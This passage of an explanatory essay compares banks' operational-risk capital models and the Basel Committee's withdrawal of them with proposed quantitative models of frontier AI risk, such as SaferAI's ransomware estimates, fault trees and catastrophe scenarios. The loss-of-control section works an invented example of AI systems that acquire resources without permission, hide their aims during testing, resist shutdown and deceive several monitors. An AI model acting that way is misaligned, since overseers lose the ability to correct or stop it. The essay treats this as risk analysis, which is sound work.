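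The second result makes more sense, because the original curve already implied a loss above €200 million about once in 280 years. The scenario added almost no information, yet counting it as a full loss more than doubled the requirement. Dutta and Babbel, in *Scenario Analysis in the Measurement of Operational Risk Capital*, called the use of scenarios in capital models "arbitrary and often inaccurate". They proposed a method called change of measure, which adjusts the probabilities in the historical distribution to account for scenarios and shows how much each scenario affects the total.

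Bayesian updating, the approach that Shevchenko favoured, makes the weight explicit. For a Poisson frequency, the bank can express the experts' answer as a gamma distribution, with a shape a and a rate b, whose mean is a/b. If the bank then observes n events in t years, its new estimate is

λ = (a + n) / (b + t)

With a = 1 and b = 20, the experts' estimate of "once in 20 years" has the same weight as 20 years of records containing one event. After ten years without a rogue trader, the estimate falls to once in 30 years. If one case occurs in that time, it rises to once in 15 years. But a = 5 and b = 100 also express "once in 20 years", and with them ten years without a case would lower the estimate only to once in 22 years. The bank must decide how much confidence its experts deserve, and because these events are so rare, it may wait decades for evidence that it chose wrongly.

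Four of the 42 banks based their models on scenarios alone. Such a model gives each scenario its own frequency and severity distributions, simulates them all and adds up the losses for each year. Loss records affect the result only through the experts' judgment. This avoids counting the same evidence twice, which can happen when experts base a scenario on a past loss and the model also includes that loss as data. The Committee had reported in 2006 that many banks had no established way to prevent this double counting.

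### Modelling how the loss happens

Some researchers and banks modelled the events that lead to a loss. These causal models are probably the closest banking equivalent to the AI risk models now under discussion, which also divide the path to a harm into steps and estimate each one. ORX's *Exploring risk exposure methodologies* describes structured scenarios, a family of such models, as something of a bridge between loss distribution models and ordinary scenario analysis.

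One version is the exposure, occurrence and impact (XOI) method. Patrick Naim, chief executive of the consultancy Elseware, explains it in *Industrialising the challenge process*. Exposure is whatever the event could affect, such as people, systems or products. Occurrence is the probability that the event affects it, and impact is the resulting cost.

For the rogue trader, the exposure might be 500 traders. Suppose each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying to hide a large position in a given year, and early controls stop 90% of attempts. The expected number of serious cases is 500 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years. The impact is the size of the hidden position multiplied by the percentage it loses, so a €1 billion position that loses 20% costs €200 million. The frequency and severe loss are the same as in the workshop, but a reviewer can now question each part separately.

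These parts can be connected in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node represents an uncertain quantity whose probabilities depend on the nodes with arrows leading into it. If a shortage of back-office staff means that controls stop 80% of attempts instead of 90%, serious cases become twice as frequent. With the same severity curve, the scenario's capital figure rises from €355 million to about €520 million. The shortage might also let frauds run longer and grow larger. A network can include both effects, whereas the usual loss distribution model assumes that the number of losses and their sizes are independent.

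Neil, Häger and Andersen applied this idea to rogue trading in *Modeling operational risk in financial institutions using hybrid dynamic Bayesian networks* (2009). Their network follows an event over time as it gets past one control after another and becomes more costly. They concluded that the model could potentially explain recent large losses, a weaker result than predicting one.

*Operational risk measurement beyond the loss distribution approach* (Einemann, Fritscher and Kalkbrener, 2018) describes a related method from Deutsche Bank, whose own capital model followed the loss distribution approach. The method replaced historical severity curves with measures of what the bank currently stood to lose, and based event frequencies on those exposures instead of past counts. The paper's example is litigation, where a bank often knows a lot about a possible loss before it happens. If a customer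 sues for €300 million, the bank's lawyers can estimate the chance of losing and the likely payment, whereas a curve fitted to old settlements contains no information about that lawsuit.

Banks still need judgement after breaking a scenario into parts. In the rogue-trader example, the bank can count its traders and test some of its controls, but it has little evidence for the 1 in 1,000 chance that a trader will attempt a fraud. Kelliher and colleagues note that conditional probabilities are difficult to assess and that results are highly sensitive to the links between nodes. Naim adds that exposed units should be independent, which is hard to arrange. He warns against false precision and recommends aiming for a reasonable order of magnitude.

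Banks can partly check such judgements by comparing them with those of other banks. In *A pilot project for peer benchmarking of operational risk scenarios*, Condamin describes how eight US banks used XOI to compare their results and the drivers behind them. Two banks with similar totals could discover that one expected frequent small frauds and the other rare large ones. Agreement would not prove the estimates right, since banks can share mistaken assumptions.

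It is unclear how many banks used causal models to set regulatory capital. The Committee's 2008 survey has no separate category for them, and Einemann and colleagues published their method six months after the Committee decided to abolish the AMA. The AMA's record is therefore mostly evidence about fitted loss curves and workshop estimates, and much less about causal models.

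## Why did the Basel Committee withdraw the internal models?

The Basel Committee gave two main reasons for abolishing the AMA. Banks' models were so complex and varied that nobody could compare their results, and the AMA had left some banks with too little capital. The Committee also abolished or restricted several other kinds of internal model in the same reform, so part of the explanation is unrelated to operational risk.

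### From open rules to abolition

In 2001, supervisors had to decide how the most sophisticated banks should model operational risk. Prescribing one method would have meant picking a winner among rival techniques, according to *Adios AMA*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net. The field was still new, and the Committee left the choice to the banks.

By late 2014, doubts about models of all kinds were public. That November, the Basel Committee (2014) told the G20 summit that banks' capital ratios varied materially for reasons other than the riskiness of their portfolios, and suggested that the AMA might need simplifying. According to Risk.net's *Basel Committee to consult on scrapping op risk modelling*, regulators then floated several repairs, such as using a percentile below 99.9% and making better use of scenario analysis. Most people in the field thought abolition was less likely.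 But in the same article, from late 2015, the Committee's secretary general, William Coen, said he expected the Committee to propose abolishing the AMA. He said there was broad agreement that it "has not worked as intended".

After reviewing banks' modelling practices and the resulting capital figures, the Basel Committee formally proposed removing the AMA on 4 March 2016. Credit Suisse (2016), which had used an approved model since 2007, complained that the consultation asked three questions about the new formula and none about withdrawing the models. Since Coen had announced the plan months earlier, the Committee had probably decided to withdraw the models before it asked for comments.

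### Complexity, comparability and too little capital

The Committee argued that the AMA's complexity and the wide range of modelling practices had made risk-weighted assets more variable, which eroded confidence in the capital ratios that banks calculated from them.

Suppose two banks have the same operational risk, and each has €40 billion of capital and €300 billion of risk-weighted assets for credit and market risk. One bank's model gives an operational risk requirement of €4 billion and the other's gives €8 billion. Multiplying these by 12.5 adds €50 billion to the first bank's risk-weighted assets and €100 billion to the second's, so the first reports a capital ratio of 11.4% and the second reports 10%. An investor would conclude that the first bank was safer, even though the banks differed only in their models.

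Banks' capital figures can differ for good reason. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (2016), the UK's professional body for actuaries, pointed out in its response that a private bank for wealthy clients, a domestic retail bank and an investment bank face different operational risks. The Committee's complaint therefore holds only if the figures varied by more than differences in risk can explain. This is hard to prove because, as the data consortium ORX noted in *Proposed Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016), a perfect test of comparability would require knowing the "true" capital figure.

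In ORX's data from 54 banks, approved operational risk capital in 2015 equalled 31.7% of income at the median US bank and 13.7% at the median European one. This gap isn't a clean measure of the AMA's effect, because the US banks were larger on average and the sample included banks on the simpler methods. But even defenders of the AMA, such as Peters and colleagues and Credit Suisse, accepted that the variety of methods had hindered comparison.

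Models can agree with one another and still all set capital too low. The Basel Committee (2016) made this separate criticism in the press release for the March proposal. *Finalising Basel III* (2017), its short guide to the final reforms, says that capital requirements had not covered some banks' losses, and that the sources of such losses, including fines for misconduct, are hard to predict with internal models.

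But the simpler methods had the same weakness. The actuaries judged that the business-line method had proved inadequate when British banks had to pay for mis-selling payment protection insurance and manipulating the LIBOR interest rate benchmark. These misconduct losses were a good reason to require more capital, but they were not evidence that a formula would have predicted them any better than a model.

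### A wider loss of faith in models

The December 2017 reforms came with a more general case against internal models. The guide states that banks have an incentive to minimise their risk weights when their own models set the minimum requirement, and that nobody can reliably model certain assets, such as loans to borrowers who rarely default. The Committee still held that internal models should, in principle, measure risk more accurately than supervisors' standard methods.

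The Basel Committee's page introducing the final standard, *Basel III* (2017), also notes that many people lost faith in risk-weighted ratios at the peak of the financial crisis. The AMA was probably a minor cause, because the crisis peaked only about two years after the full Basel II text appeared and credit risk accounts for most of a typical bank's requirement. Central Banking's *Regulators push back at complaints of fatigue* reports that Andrea Enria, then chair of the European Banking Authority, called wide differences between banks with similar portfolios "not sustainable", but he too was speaking about risk-weighted capital in general.

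Some respondents to the consultation criticised the AMA on grounds that the Committee had not stressed. The actuaries strongly believed that banks would have rejected any model or scenario that implied much more capital than the business-line method, even if it later proved right. They offered no data for this. Peters and colleagues accepted that complex models give banks a significant chance to game the system and reduce their capital. Credit Suisse, which wanted to keep its model, wrote that the 99.9th percentile was "always too ambitious" because the available data could not give acceptable precision.

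Research by Filippo Curti and Marco Migueis of the Federal Reserve also supported abolishing the internal models. They found that a bank's past losses help predict its exposure to very large losses, according to Credit Suisse's summary of their paper. If so, a regulator could capture some of the differences between banks without an internal model. Credit Suisse doubted that a result from US banks would hold worldwide.

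### Which models did the Committee keep?

The Committee was stricter about internal models for operational risk than for most other risks. The table shows its decision for each kind of model. Credit valuation adjustment (CVA) risk is the risk that derivatives lose value because the other party to the contract has become less creditworthy.

| Risk | Decision on banks' own models |
|---|---|
| Operational | Removed |
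| CVA | Removed |
| Credit: shares | Removed |
| Credit: financial institutions, and companies in groups with revenue above €500 million | Advanced version removed, simpler version kept |
| Credit: other companies, specialised lending, households and very small businesses | Kept |
| Market | Kept under revised rules |

In the simpler version of a credit model, the bank estimates how likely a borrower is to default, and supervisors supply the other inputs. In the advanced version, the bank also estimates how much it would lose if the borrower defaulted. The Committee set minimum values for the bank's estimates.

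It also introduced an output floor, under which a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard methods give. If the standard methods give €400 billion and the bank's models give €240 billion, the bank must use €290 billion. In its announcement of the reforms, the Basel Committee said that a country could comply without allowing any internal models.

In March 2016, the Committee proposed to remove credit risk models where banks could not estimate the inputs "sufficiently reliably", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BCBS consults on proposed measures to reduce variation in credit risk-weighted assets* (2016). Banking Day's *Basel Committee signals preference for simplified, standardised risk models* quotes a passage explaining that this is difficult because the rarer defaults are, the more observations a bank needs.

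Default rates are harder to estimate for large companies than for households because large companies rarely default. A bank with 10,000 household loans and a 2% default rate would see about 200 defaults a year, enough to estimate the rate to within about 7% either way. With 1,000 large corporate borrowers and a default rate of 0.05%, it would see about one default every two years. After 20 years it would have seen about ten, and its estimate would still be uncertain by about 30%. Both figures assume that defaults are independent, but they cluster in recessions, which makes the estimates less certain.

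The Committee also had some evidence that models worked where data were plentiful. The *Second report on risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2016) used data from 35 large banks on lending to households and smaller businesses. Averaged across the banks, the estimated default probabilities bore a reasonable relationship to actual defaults. An average can hide large errors at individual banks, but the estimates could be compared with outcomes. Market risk models are even easier to check. If a model estimates the daily loss that should be exceeded on 1% of trading days, actual losses should exceed that estimate on two or three days a year.

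Banks also had to estimate less for credit risk. A bank estimated default rates and losses, and the Committee's formula converted them into a capital requirement at the 99.9th percentile. Any error in the formula applied to every bank in the same way. Under the AMA, each bank estimated the 99.9th percentile itself, and its choice of severity curve could change the result several-fold. In this respect, a developer's estimate of the yearly probability that its AI model contributes to a catastrophe resembles an AMA figure much more than a default rate.

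A lack of data can't be the whole explanation, because the Committee also removed the CVA models, even though derivatives markets produce prices every day. GlobalCapital's opinion piece *Basel isn't trying to fix bank models, it wants them gone* argued that the Committee wanted to abolish all internal models but could not yet do so for credit risk, where the new rules would affect around 70% of the assets of large, sophisticated banks. The final reforms only partly support this, because they let banks keep using the advanced models for household lending. But the Committee surely considered how disruptive abolition would be, and it was much less disruptive for operational risk.

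The banking industry also fought harder for its credit models than for its operational risk models. In a joint news release, four trade associations called the proposed limits on credit models the "most significant conceptual change" to the framework since Basel II (ISDA, 2016). Less than three weeks earlier, one of the four, the Global Financial Markets Association, had written to the Committee about operational risk with the Institute of International Finance. They wrote merely that they "note the basis" for withdrawing the AMA, defended the models briefly, and spent most of the letter on the replacement formula.

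### The case for repairing the AMA

Other industry bodies also focused on the replacement. The British Bankers' Association agreed that the framework needed revising. The European Banking Federation's *EBF Final Response to the BCBS Consultative Document* (2016) supports the goals of simplicity and comparability, but objects that the draft formula depends on a bank's size and past losses and ignores risks that have not yet caused a loss. Cost was a large part of the complaint. ORX found that 75% of its 54 banks would need more operational risk capital under the draft, with a median increase of 33%.

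Banks valued the work that went into the models. In January 2016, ORX surveyed 53 banks, some using the AMA and some using simpler methods, and 95% considered internal methods beneficial for determining capital. They most often credited the inputs, especially scenario analysis and loss data, with improving how they managed risk, while only 32% credited the final capital figures.

Peters and colleagues made the fullest argument for keeping the AMA. They thought the Committee should standardise the models, and said so in a formal response that declared their independence from any corporate interest. Under their proposal, every bank would model losses separately for each of the 56 combinations of business line and event type, then add up the results by a standard procedure. Loss frequency would follow a Poisson distribution and severity a generalised gamma distribution, a flexible family that,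 they wrote, includes the lognormal, Weibull, gamma and Pareto curves. Banks would no longer choose among those curves, because the fitting procedure would determine which one applied.

The regulator would also specify a core set of indicators, such as overloaded staff or failing controls. A regression would adjust the modelled frequency and severity of losses according to these indicators, and each bank would estimate the strength of the effect from its own data. This would give control indicators a defined place in the calculation, which most AMA banks had not managed to do. Banks would still make some choices themselves, such as whether to use Bayesian methods to include expert opinion.

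Common rules would remove the differences caused by banks' choices of method, but not those caused by chance. The bank in the earlier example estimated a Pareto index of 1.5 from 50 losses, with a standard error of 1.5/√50, or about 0.21. Two banks with the same risk and the same method could easily arrive at 1.29 and 1.71. Their capital figures would then be about €1.28 billion and €217 million, a sixfold difference. Splitting the data among 56 categories would leave even fewer losses for each estimate.

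One fix that regulators had suggested, using a lower percentile, would have reduced this problem. At the 99th percentile, the same two banks would get about €214 million and €57 million, just under a fourfold difference. The regulator could then multiply every bank's figure by a fixed number to restore the intended level of safety. This would have made the AMA more like the credit models, with banks estimating something closer to their experience and a common rule covering the rest. The multiplier would still have been a guess about the tail, but it would have been the same for every bank.

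Credit Suisse proposed keeping the models and using a revised standard formula as a benchmark for them, which it had understood to be the Committee's own plan at the end of 2014. Using the benchmark as a floor would have limited the reward for producing a low figure, but it would not have corrected figures that were too high by chance. Banks at the floor would also have had to maintain an expensive model that had no effect on their capital requirement.

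### Was ten years a fair trial?

Credit Suisse thought it was "too soon to abandon the internal model experiment", and the period was indeed a short one for testing the models' accuracy. The Committee's survey of AMA practice covered 42 banks, which would accumulate 420 bank-years in a decade. If every model were correct and bad years were independent, the expected number of losses above the 99.9% figure would be 0.42, and the chance of seeing none would be 66%. If such losses were five times as likely as the models implied, the chance of seeing none would still be 12%. A decade without such a loss would therefore have been weak evidence that the models worked.

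A bad decade is more informative, because if the models were correct, the probability of three or more such losses among the 42 banks in ten years would be below 1%. But the financial crisis hit many banks at once, so their bad years were not independent and the true probability would be higher. The Committee said that capital had been insufficient at "some banks", but Credit Suisse complained that the consultation paper contained no evidence to support the changes. Without knowing how many banks had fallen short and by how much, outsiders could not judge how badly the models had failed.

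Ten years was a much better test of convergence, since anyone could see whether banks' methods were becoming more alike. Peters and colleagues wrote in 2016 that convergence was "still occurring", and gave three reasons for the delay. Operational risk covers many different processes, banks in different countries suffer different losses, and the field was less mature than credit or market risk. More time would have helped the field mature, but it would hardly have reduced the differences between processes or between countries.

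Credit Suisse partly blamed national regulators, whose differing approaches had, in its view, kept best practice from emerging. If that is right, the supervisors were partly responsible for the variation they later cited as a reason for abolishing the AMA. The decade was a reasonable trial of letting banks choose their own methods and waiting for them to agree. The Committee never tried an AMA with one prescribed model or a lower percentile, so its experience provides little evidence of how much better either would have worked.

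## How do the proposed models of frontier AI risk produce a number?

Most proposed models of AI risk divide the path to a harm into steps and put a number on each, like the causal models that some banks tried. They also need a link between an AI system's test results and the probability of harm in the outside world, which banks did not need.

The most detailed proposal is *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI. It describes a six-step method intended to support specific claims, for instance that once AI models reach a certain score on a test, expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year with 90% confidence.

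### From a test score to a probability

The modeller first chooses scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. For cybercrime, Murray and colleagues count 560 possible combinations, too many to model. They discard implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence sites, and favour those that were common in the past or in which AI seems likely to help the attacker.

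The next step is to split each scenario into quantities that somebody can estimate. For deliberate attacks there are four:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The probability of success is the most complicated of these, so the method divides it further into steps that must all succeed. Sometimes attackers can try two independent routes through a step. If the routes work with probabilities a and b, the step succeeds with probability a + b − ab.

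Dividing the attack into smaller steps makes each step easier to picture and to match with a test. But a detailed model leaves out routes that nobody has listed, while an expert who estimates a whole phase of the attack can allow for them. Experts may also imagine different routes for different steps, and the combined figure may then not correspond to any attack that could happen.

The third step is to estimate a baseline, the harm that attackers would cause without AI. This estimate relies mostly on historical attack rates and incident reports, which experts then review. Uplift is the difference that AI makes to the baseline.

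To estimate uplift, the modeller needs a measure of what an AI system can do. Murray and colleagues use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They prefer these to controlled studies of people working with and without AI, which are expensive and apply only to the AI models tested. A benchmark is useful here only if the best AI models still fail many of its tasks and the modeller can rank the tasks by difficulty.

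Experts then connect the benchmark to the scenario. For each of about five tasks of increasing difficulty, they assume that an AI system can solve that task and all easier ones more than nine times out of ten but usually fails at harder ones. They estimate how likely criminals with full access to the system are to complete a given step of the attack. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. After a group discussion, the experts estimate again.

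The experts' answers form a curve that gives a probability for each test score. When a new AI model appears, its developer can run the benchmark and read the probability off the curve without consulting the experts again. Finally, a simulation combines the curves for all the quantities into an estimate of total harm.

Murray and colleagues also describe two alternatives. Rodriguez and colleagues estimate how much AI reduces the cost of each stage of a cyberattack, focusing on stages that take at least 10% of the attacker's resources. Righetti starts from a hypothetical result of a study with human participants, such as AI raising the share of science undergraduates able to make a dangerous pathogen by ten percentage points, and asks how much more likely a deliberately caused epidemic would become.

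### A ransomware model in numbers

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. One of its models covers ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment to release it. In this model, groups of about ten people attack companies with 75 to 250 employees.

The baseline number of attackers shows how much judgement goes into a single input. The researchers began with roughly 700 groups and individuals who carry out ransomware attacks using tools supplied by larger criminal organisations. They assumed that about 200 of these were groups of the right size and that 40% of those groups attacked companies of this size. They then assumed that 40% of the remaining 80 used the form of extortion in the scenario, and that 29% of those used the scenario's method of entry.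 That left about ten groups, with a plausible range of one to 40. The 29% came from an industry survey, but the researchers called the evidence on forms of extortion "rather unclear".

They estimated that each group makes 200 attempts a year. An attempt has nine steps that can fail, each with a baseline probability of success between 50% and about 90%, and the probability that all nine succeed is 6.4%. A successful attack costs the victim about $815,000, made up of $650,000 for recovery and an average ransom of $165,000. The ransom figure assumes that 30% of victims pay $550,000 and the rest pay nothing. Rounding the damage to $0.8 million gives the baseline:

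10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The researchers checked this against an outside figure. If everyone in the ransomware business earned as much per person as these ten groups, ransom payments would total about $600 million a year. A blockchain analysis firm put the actual total for 2024 at $813 million. This suggests that the baseline is about the right size, but it does not test the estimates for AI.

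The AI estimates rest on two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 security puzzles like those in hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. The model uses one benchmark for each quantity. BountyBench informs the number of attackers and the early steps of the attack, and Cybench informs some later steps and the damage. Some of these matches are weak, and the researchers concede that ransom size probably has little to do with either benchmark.

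They then estimated the risk at two levels of AI capability. The "state of the art" setting represents the best results as of October 2025, when the leading AI models could solve 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. The "saturated" setting represents an AI model that solves both benchmarks. Frontier models have improved greatly since October 2025, so the saturated setting probably describes them better now.

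The table gives the most likely value of each quantity. The probability of success is the product of the nine published step values. The last row is the product of the four rows above it. The damage row includes the probability that the victim pays.

| Quantity | Without AI | AI of October 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking groups | 10 | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
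| Probability of success | 6.4% | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| Damage per success | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 |
| Yearly harm | about $100 million | about $260 million | about $590 million |

In the table, the AI of October 2025 raises the number of groups by 20%, attempts by 8%, damage by 12% and the probability of success by about 70%. None of these changes is dramatic alone, but together they multiply the harm by about two and a half. The probability of success rises most because it is the product of the chances of success at nine steps. If all nine steps had the same chance, an overall probability of 6.4% would mean about 74% per step, and raising each step to 79% would nearly double the overall probability.

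To get the figures in the AI columns, Murray and colleagues prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. They also put the questions for this scenario to nine human experts, whose estimates implied a much larger increase in harm.

### What the simulation adds

The researchers warn against multiplying most likely values, as the table does, because the result is not a meaningful summary of what the experts believe. They calculate their own totals with a simulation that picks an expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this 100,000 times. Each run uses only one expert's ranges, so the estimates of someone who is pessimistic about every step stay together instead of being mixed with other experts' estimates.

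For the AI of October 2025, the most likely simulated total is $103 million a year, and 90% of the results lie between about $9 million and $1.7 billion. For AI that solves both benchmarks, the most likely total is $196 million and the 90% range is $30 million to $2.9 billion.

The $103 million figure comes from a simulation, whereas the $102 million baseline comes from multiplying single estimates, so comparing them doesn't show AI's effect. The comparable product with AI is about $260 million. The simulated figure is lower because the experts' ranges include very low probabilities, and a very low value for any one step makes the whole product small. The most likely probability of success in the simulation is 1.6%, compared with 11% when the most likely values for each step are multiplied together. Anyone who used such a model to set a limit would therefore have to specify which summary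 to use.

Murray and colleagues compare the settings by their means. On that measure, the AI of October 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios and appeared to reduce it in two: espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought AI tools might sometimes hinder skilled attackers, but the apparent reduction was partly an artefact of how the method turns a range into a mean.

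For unbounded quantities such as the number of attackers, the method uses a distribution whose mean is (a + 4m + b)/6, where a is the minimum, m the most likely value and b the maximum. With baseline values of 1, 10 and 40, the mean is 13.5. Suppose a simulated expert thinks AI will attract more attackers and raises the most likely value to 11, but gives a narrower range of 8 to 15. The mean falls to about 11.2. In the study, the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline's, which lowered the mean in this way.

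The range in these results also means something different from a percentile in the loss distribution approach. A bank's 99.9th percentile described an exceptionally bad year, with the model's parameters held fixed. The SaferAI simulation varies the parameters and calculates only the average yearly harm for each set. Its upper figure of $1.7 billion means that, on the experts' estimates, there is a 5% chance that this average is higher, not that one year in 20 will be that bad.

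For this kind of ransomware, the difference between average and bad years may be fairly small. The baseline implies 128 successful attacks a year, and if attacks were independent, that number would typically vary by about 9% from year to year. Uncertainty about the average is far greater, with the top of the 90% range about 200 times the bottom. For a rare catastrophe, the average could be a poor guide, because most years would have no loss and one year might have an enormous one. Murray and colleagues mention an extension that would simulate uncertain parameters in an outer loop and each year's events in an inner loop, but they left it out to keep the model simple.

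The AI model has one advantage in that its results show the uncertainty about its inputs, which a bank's single capital figure did not show. However, the results omit the variation between years, which banks did measure.

### Orders of magnitude instead of precise probabilities

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, argues that precise probabilities make little sense for events with hardly any history. Its framework therefore sorts likelihood and severity into broad bands, each covering about an order of magnitude. The framework adapts probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear engineers use to calculate how combinations of failures could damage a reactor core.

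The assessor begins with what the AI system can do, what it knows and what tools or access it has. For each of these features, the assessor asks what harm could follow and traces the path from the system to society, working forwards from the feature and backwards from the harm. The evidence includes test results, experience with similar systems and theoretical arguments. The assessor records the assumptions behind each estimate, and a workbook then combines the estimates into a report card. The report card is meant to inform decisions throughout the system's life, alongside other evidence and the decision-maker's criteria for acceptable risk.

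Murray and colleagues describe the scale as a matrix with ten levels, on which severity runs from marginal to globally catastrophic. They also give the formula that the framework suggests for likelihood:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 25% chance that a system has a dangerous capability, a 4% chance that somebody then misuses it, and a 1% chance that the misuse causes a disaster. The product is 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. With bands, the assessor doesn't have to choose between 1 in 9,000 and 1 in 11,000. But if each of the three probabilities is three times too low, the product is 27 times too low, and the assessor will place the risk at least one band too low.

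The size ranges and short lists of frequencies used in bank workshops were similar but much narrower, because the capital calculation required a specific sum. The AI framework requires only a risk level, so it can use vaguer answers.

Wisakanto and colleagues also point out that nobody can break a large AI model into components and combine their failure rates, as engineers can for a power station. An AI system may also find a new way to fail, for instance by meeting its objective in a way its designers never considered. The nearest banking equivalent is perhaps the rogue trader, who searches for gaps in a bank's controls.

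### Fault trees for loss of control

Most of the examples so far involve a person who misuses AI. Loss of control means people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, and it may not need a human attacker. Murray and colleagues believe their method can cover loss of control, but note that there is no baseline because it cannot happen without AI.

A fault tree can estimate the probability of such an event by starting from the failure and working back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. An event tree works forwards from the failure to its possible consequences. A "bow-tie" diagram joins the two, with the failure in the middle. Touzet and colleagues include all three among the engineering tools they adapt to AI. The inputs are the probability that each threat arises and the probability that each safeguard fails, and the output is the probability of losing control within a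 chosen period. The model is mainly useful for comparing safeguards, since an analyst can strengthen one and see how far that probability falls.

Suppose, as an invented example, that there are three threats: an AI system that acquires resources without permission, one that hides its aims during testing, and one that resists being switched off. Each has a 20% chance of arising during the period, and each faces two safeguards that fail half the time. The probability that a given threat arises and gets past both safeguards is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%. Adding the three probabilities gives 15%. This is slightly too high because it counts cases with several failures more than once. If the threats are independent, the exact probability of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

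A Monte Carlo simulation replaces these fixed values with ranges. Here, the probability of each threat varies between 10% and 30% and the failure rate of each safeguard between 30% and 70%, with the middle values most likely. If the computer draws every input separately, 90% of the simulated sums lie between about 11% and 20%. This estimate looks fairly precise despite the vague inputs because high draws for some inputs tend to cancel low draws for others.

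That cancelling may not happen, because if AI systems turn out to be harder to supervise than expected, every safeguard is likely to be worse than expected. In the extreme case where all the inputs are high or low together, the 90% range widens to about 5% to 33%. The safeguards may also fail together in a particular incident. An AI system that can deceive one monitor may be able to deceive another, and if both always failed together, each threat would have a 10% chance of getting through instead of 5%. Banks faced the same question when they decided whether different types of loss would be high in the same years.

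### Catastrophes that nobody has imagined yet

All these methods need a list of possible harms. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) treats the list as the main problem, because nobody may have thought of some AI disasters yet. It proposes that one team write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes and that insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each. The two groups would work independently and repeat the exercise regularly. Decision-makers would receive a summary of the resulting distribution of losses.

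The proposed approach is modeled on American insurance regulation. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, insurers must estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. A 2024 data request specified the street corner and wind direction for a radioactive car bomb explosion in Atlanta, although no such attack had ever taken place. Insurers had to estimate the likely cost of property damage, business interruption and workers' compensation.

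Carpenter and colleagues start from the standard insurance formula for total losses up to time t:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of catastrophes, and each Z is the loss from one of them. Apart from notation, this is the loss distribution approach, with the same Poisson frequency and independence assumptions. The paper later extends the model to a more general random process. The main difference from banking is in the inputs, because underwriters have to estimate λ from a scenario, whereas a bank could estimate it by counting past losses.

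The choice of scenarios can greatly affect the result. Suppose the underwriters have two scenarios. One costs $50 billion and has a 0.2% chance of happening each year, and the other costs $400 billion and has a 0.05% chance. The expected loss is $0.3 billion a year. The 99.9th percentile of yearly losses is $50 billion, because the larger disaster has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a year.

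The writers then think of a third disaster, which the underwriters estimate would cost $300 billion and has a yearly probability of 0.06%. The expected loss rises to $0.48 billion, but the 99.9th percentile rises to $300 billion, because the probability of a loss of at least that size is now 0.11%. The actual danger has not changed, yet a capital rule like the AMA's would require six times as much capital. An estimate based only on past AI catastrophes would have put both the expected loss and the 99.9th percentile at zero, which is the error that Carpenter and colleagues most want to avoid.

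They also expect the exercise to calm some fears. A vague prospect of disaster can seem likely because it has no details to check. Once somebody has written down what would have to happen, an underwriter may find several points where the chain of events would probably break. Insurers, governments and AI companies would therefore get a more realistic estimate, which could be higher or lower than their first impression.

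### How the parts compare with the banks' models

| Part of the AI models | Closest banking counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Number of successful attacks a year | Loss frequency | Estimated from attackers, attempts and success rates, not from a count of the firm's losses |
| Damage per successful attack | Loss severity | SaferAI estimates an average and a range for it, not a curve for single losses |
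| Sum of random catastrophes | Loss distribution approach | Same formula, but with probabilities and costs from imagined events |
| Simulation of total harm | Simulation of yearly losses | SaferAI varies beliefs about the average year, not the events of each year |
| Expert estimates | Scenario workshops | Experts repeat each estimate for several levels of AI capability |
| Chain of attack steps | Exposure, occurrence and impact method; Bayesian networks | Many more of the inputs describe people outside the firm |
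| Bands of likelihood and severity | Interval format for scenarios | Bands are much wider |
| Benchmark scores | Control indicators | Scores change the main inputs directly |
| Baseline without AI | None | Banks estimated total losses, not the effect of one technology |

The SaferAI model most resembles the exposure, occurrence and impact method. It multiplies groups, attempts and success rates, much as the rogue-trader example multiplied traders, attempted frauds and failed controls. But those factors lay mostly inside the bank, whereas an AI developer has to estimate the numbers and skills of criminals outside the company.

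The AI risk models differ most from banking practice in their use of benchmarks. Most banks kept their control indicators out of the main calculation, but AI modellers rely mainly on converting similarly indirect evidence into probabilities. They have a better reason than the banks to try this, because AI capabilities change so quickly that past harm may be a poor guide. But no data link a score on Cybench to the success rate of real criminals, so the conversion depends entirely on judgement.

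The baseline is also new, and it could make the AI modeller's task easier. A regulator deciding whether to allow an AI model's release mainly needs to know how much harm the release would add. If the modeller has overestimated the number of criminal groups by 50%, the baseline and the estimate with AI are both too high by the same proportion, and their ratio is unaffected. The added harm in dollars would still be too high, so the baseline helps only with relative comparisons.

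### What rules and companies ask for

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls on signatory companies to model systemic risks, according to Touzet and colleagues. Murray and colleagues list the risks it covers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Modelling these risks does not necessarily mean estimating their probability. Touzet and colleagues accept that some risks suit only descriptive categories or rating scales, and give the example of the UK's National Risk Register, which plots threats on a grid of likelihood and impact.

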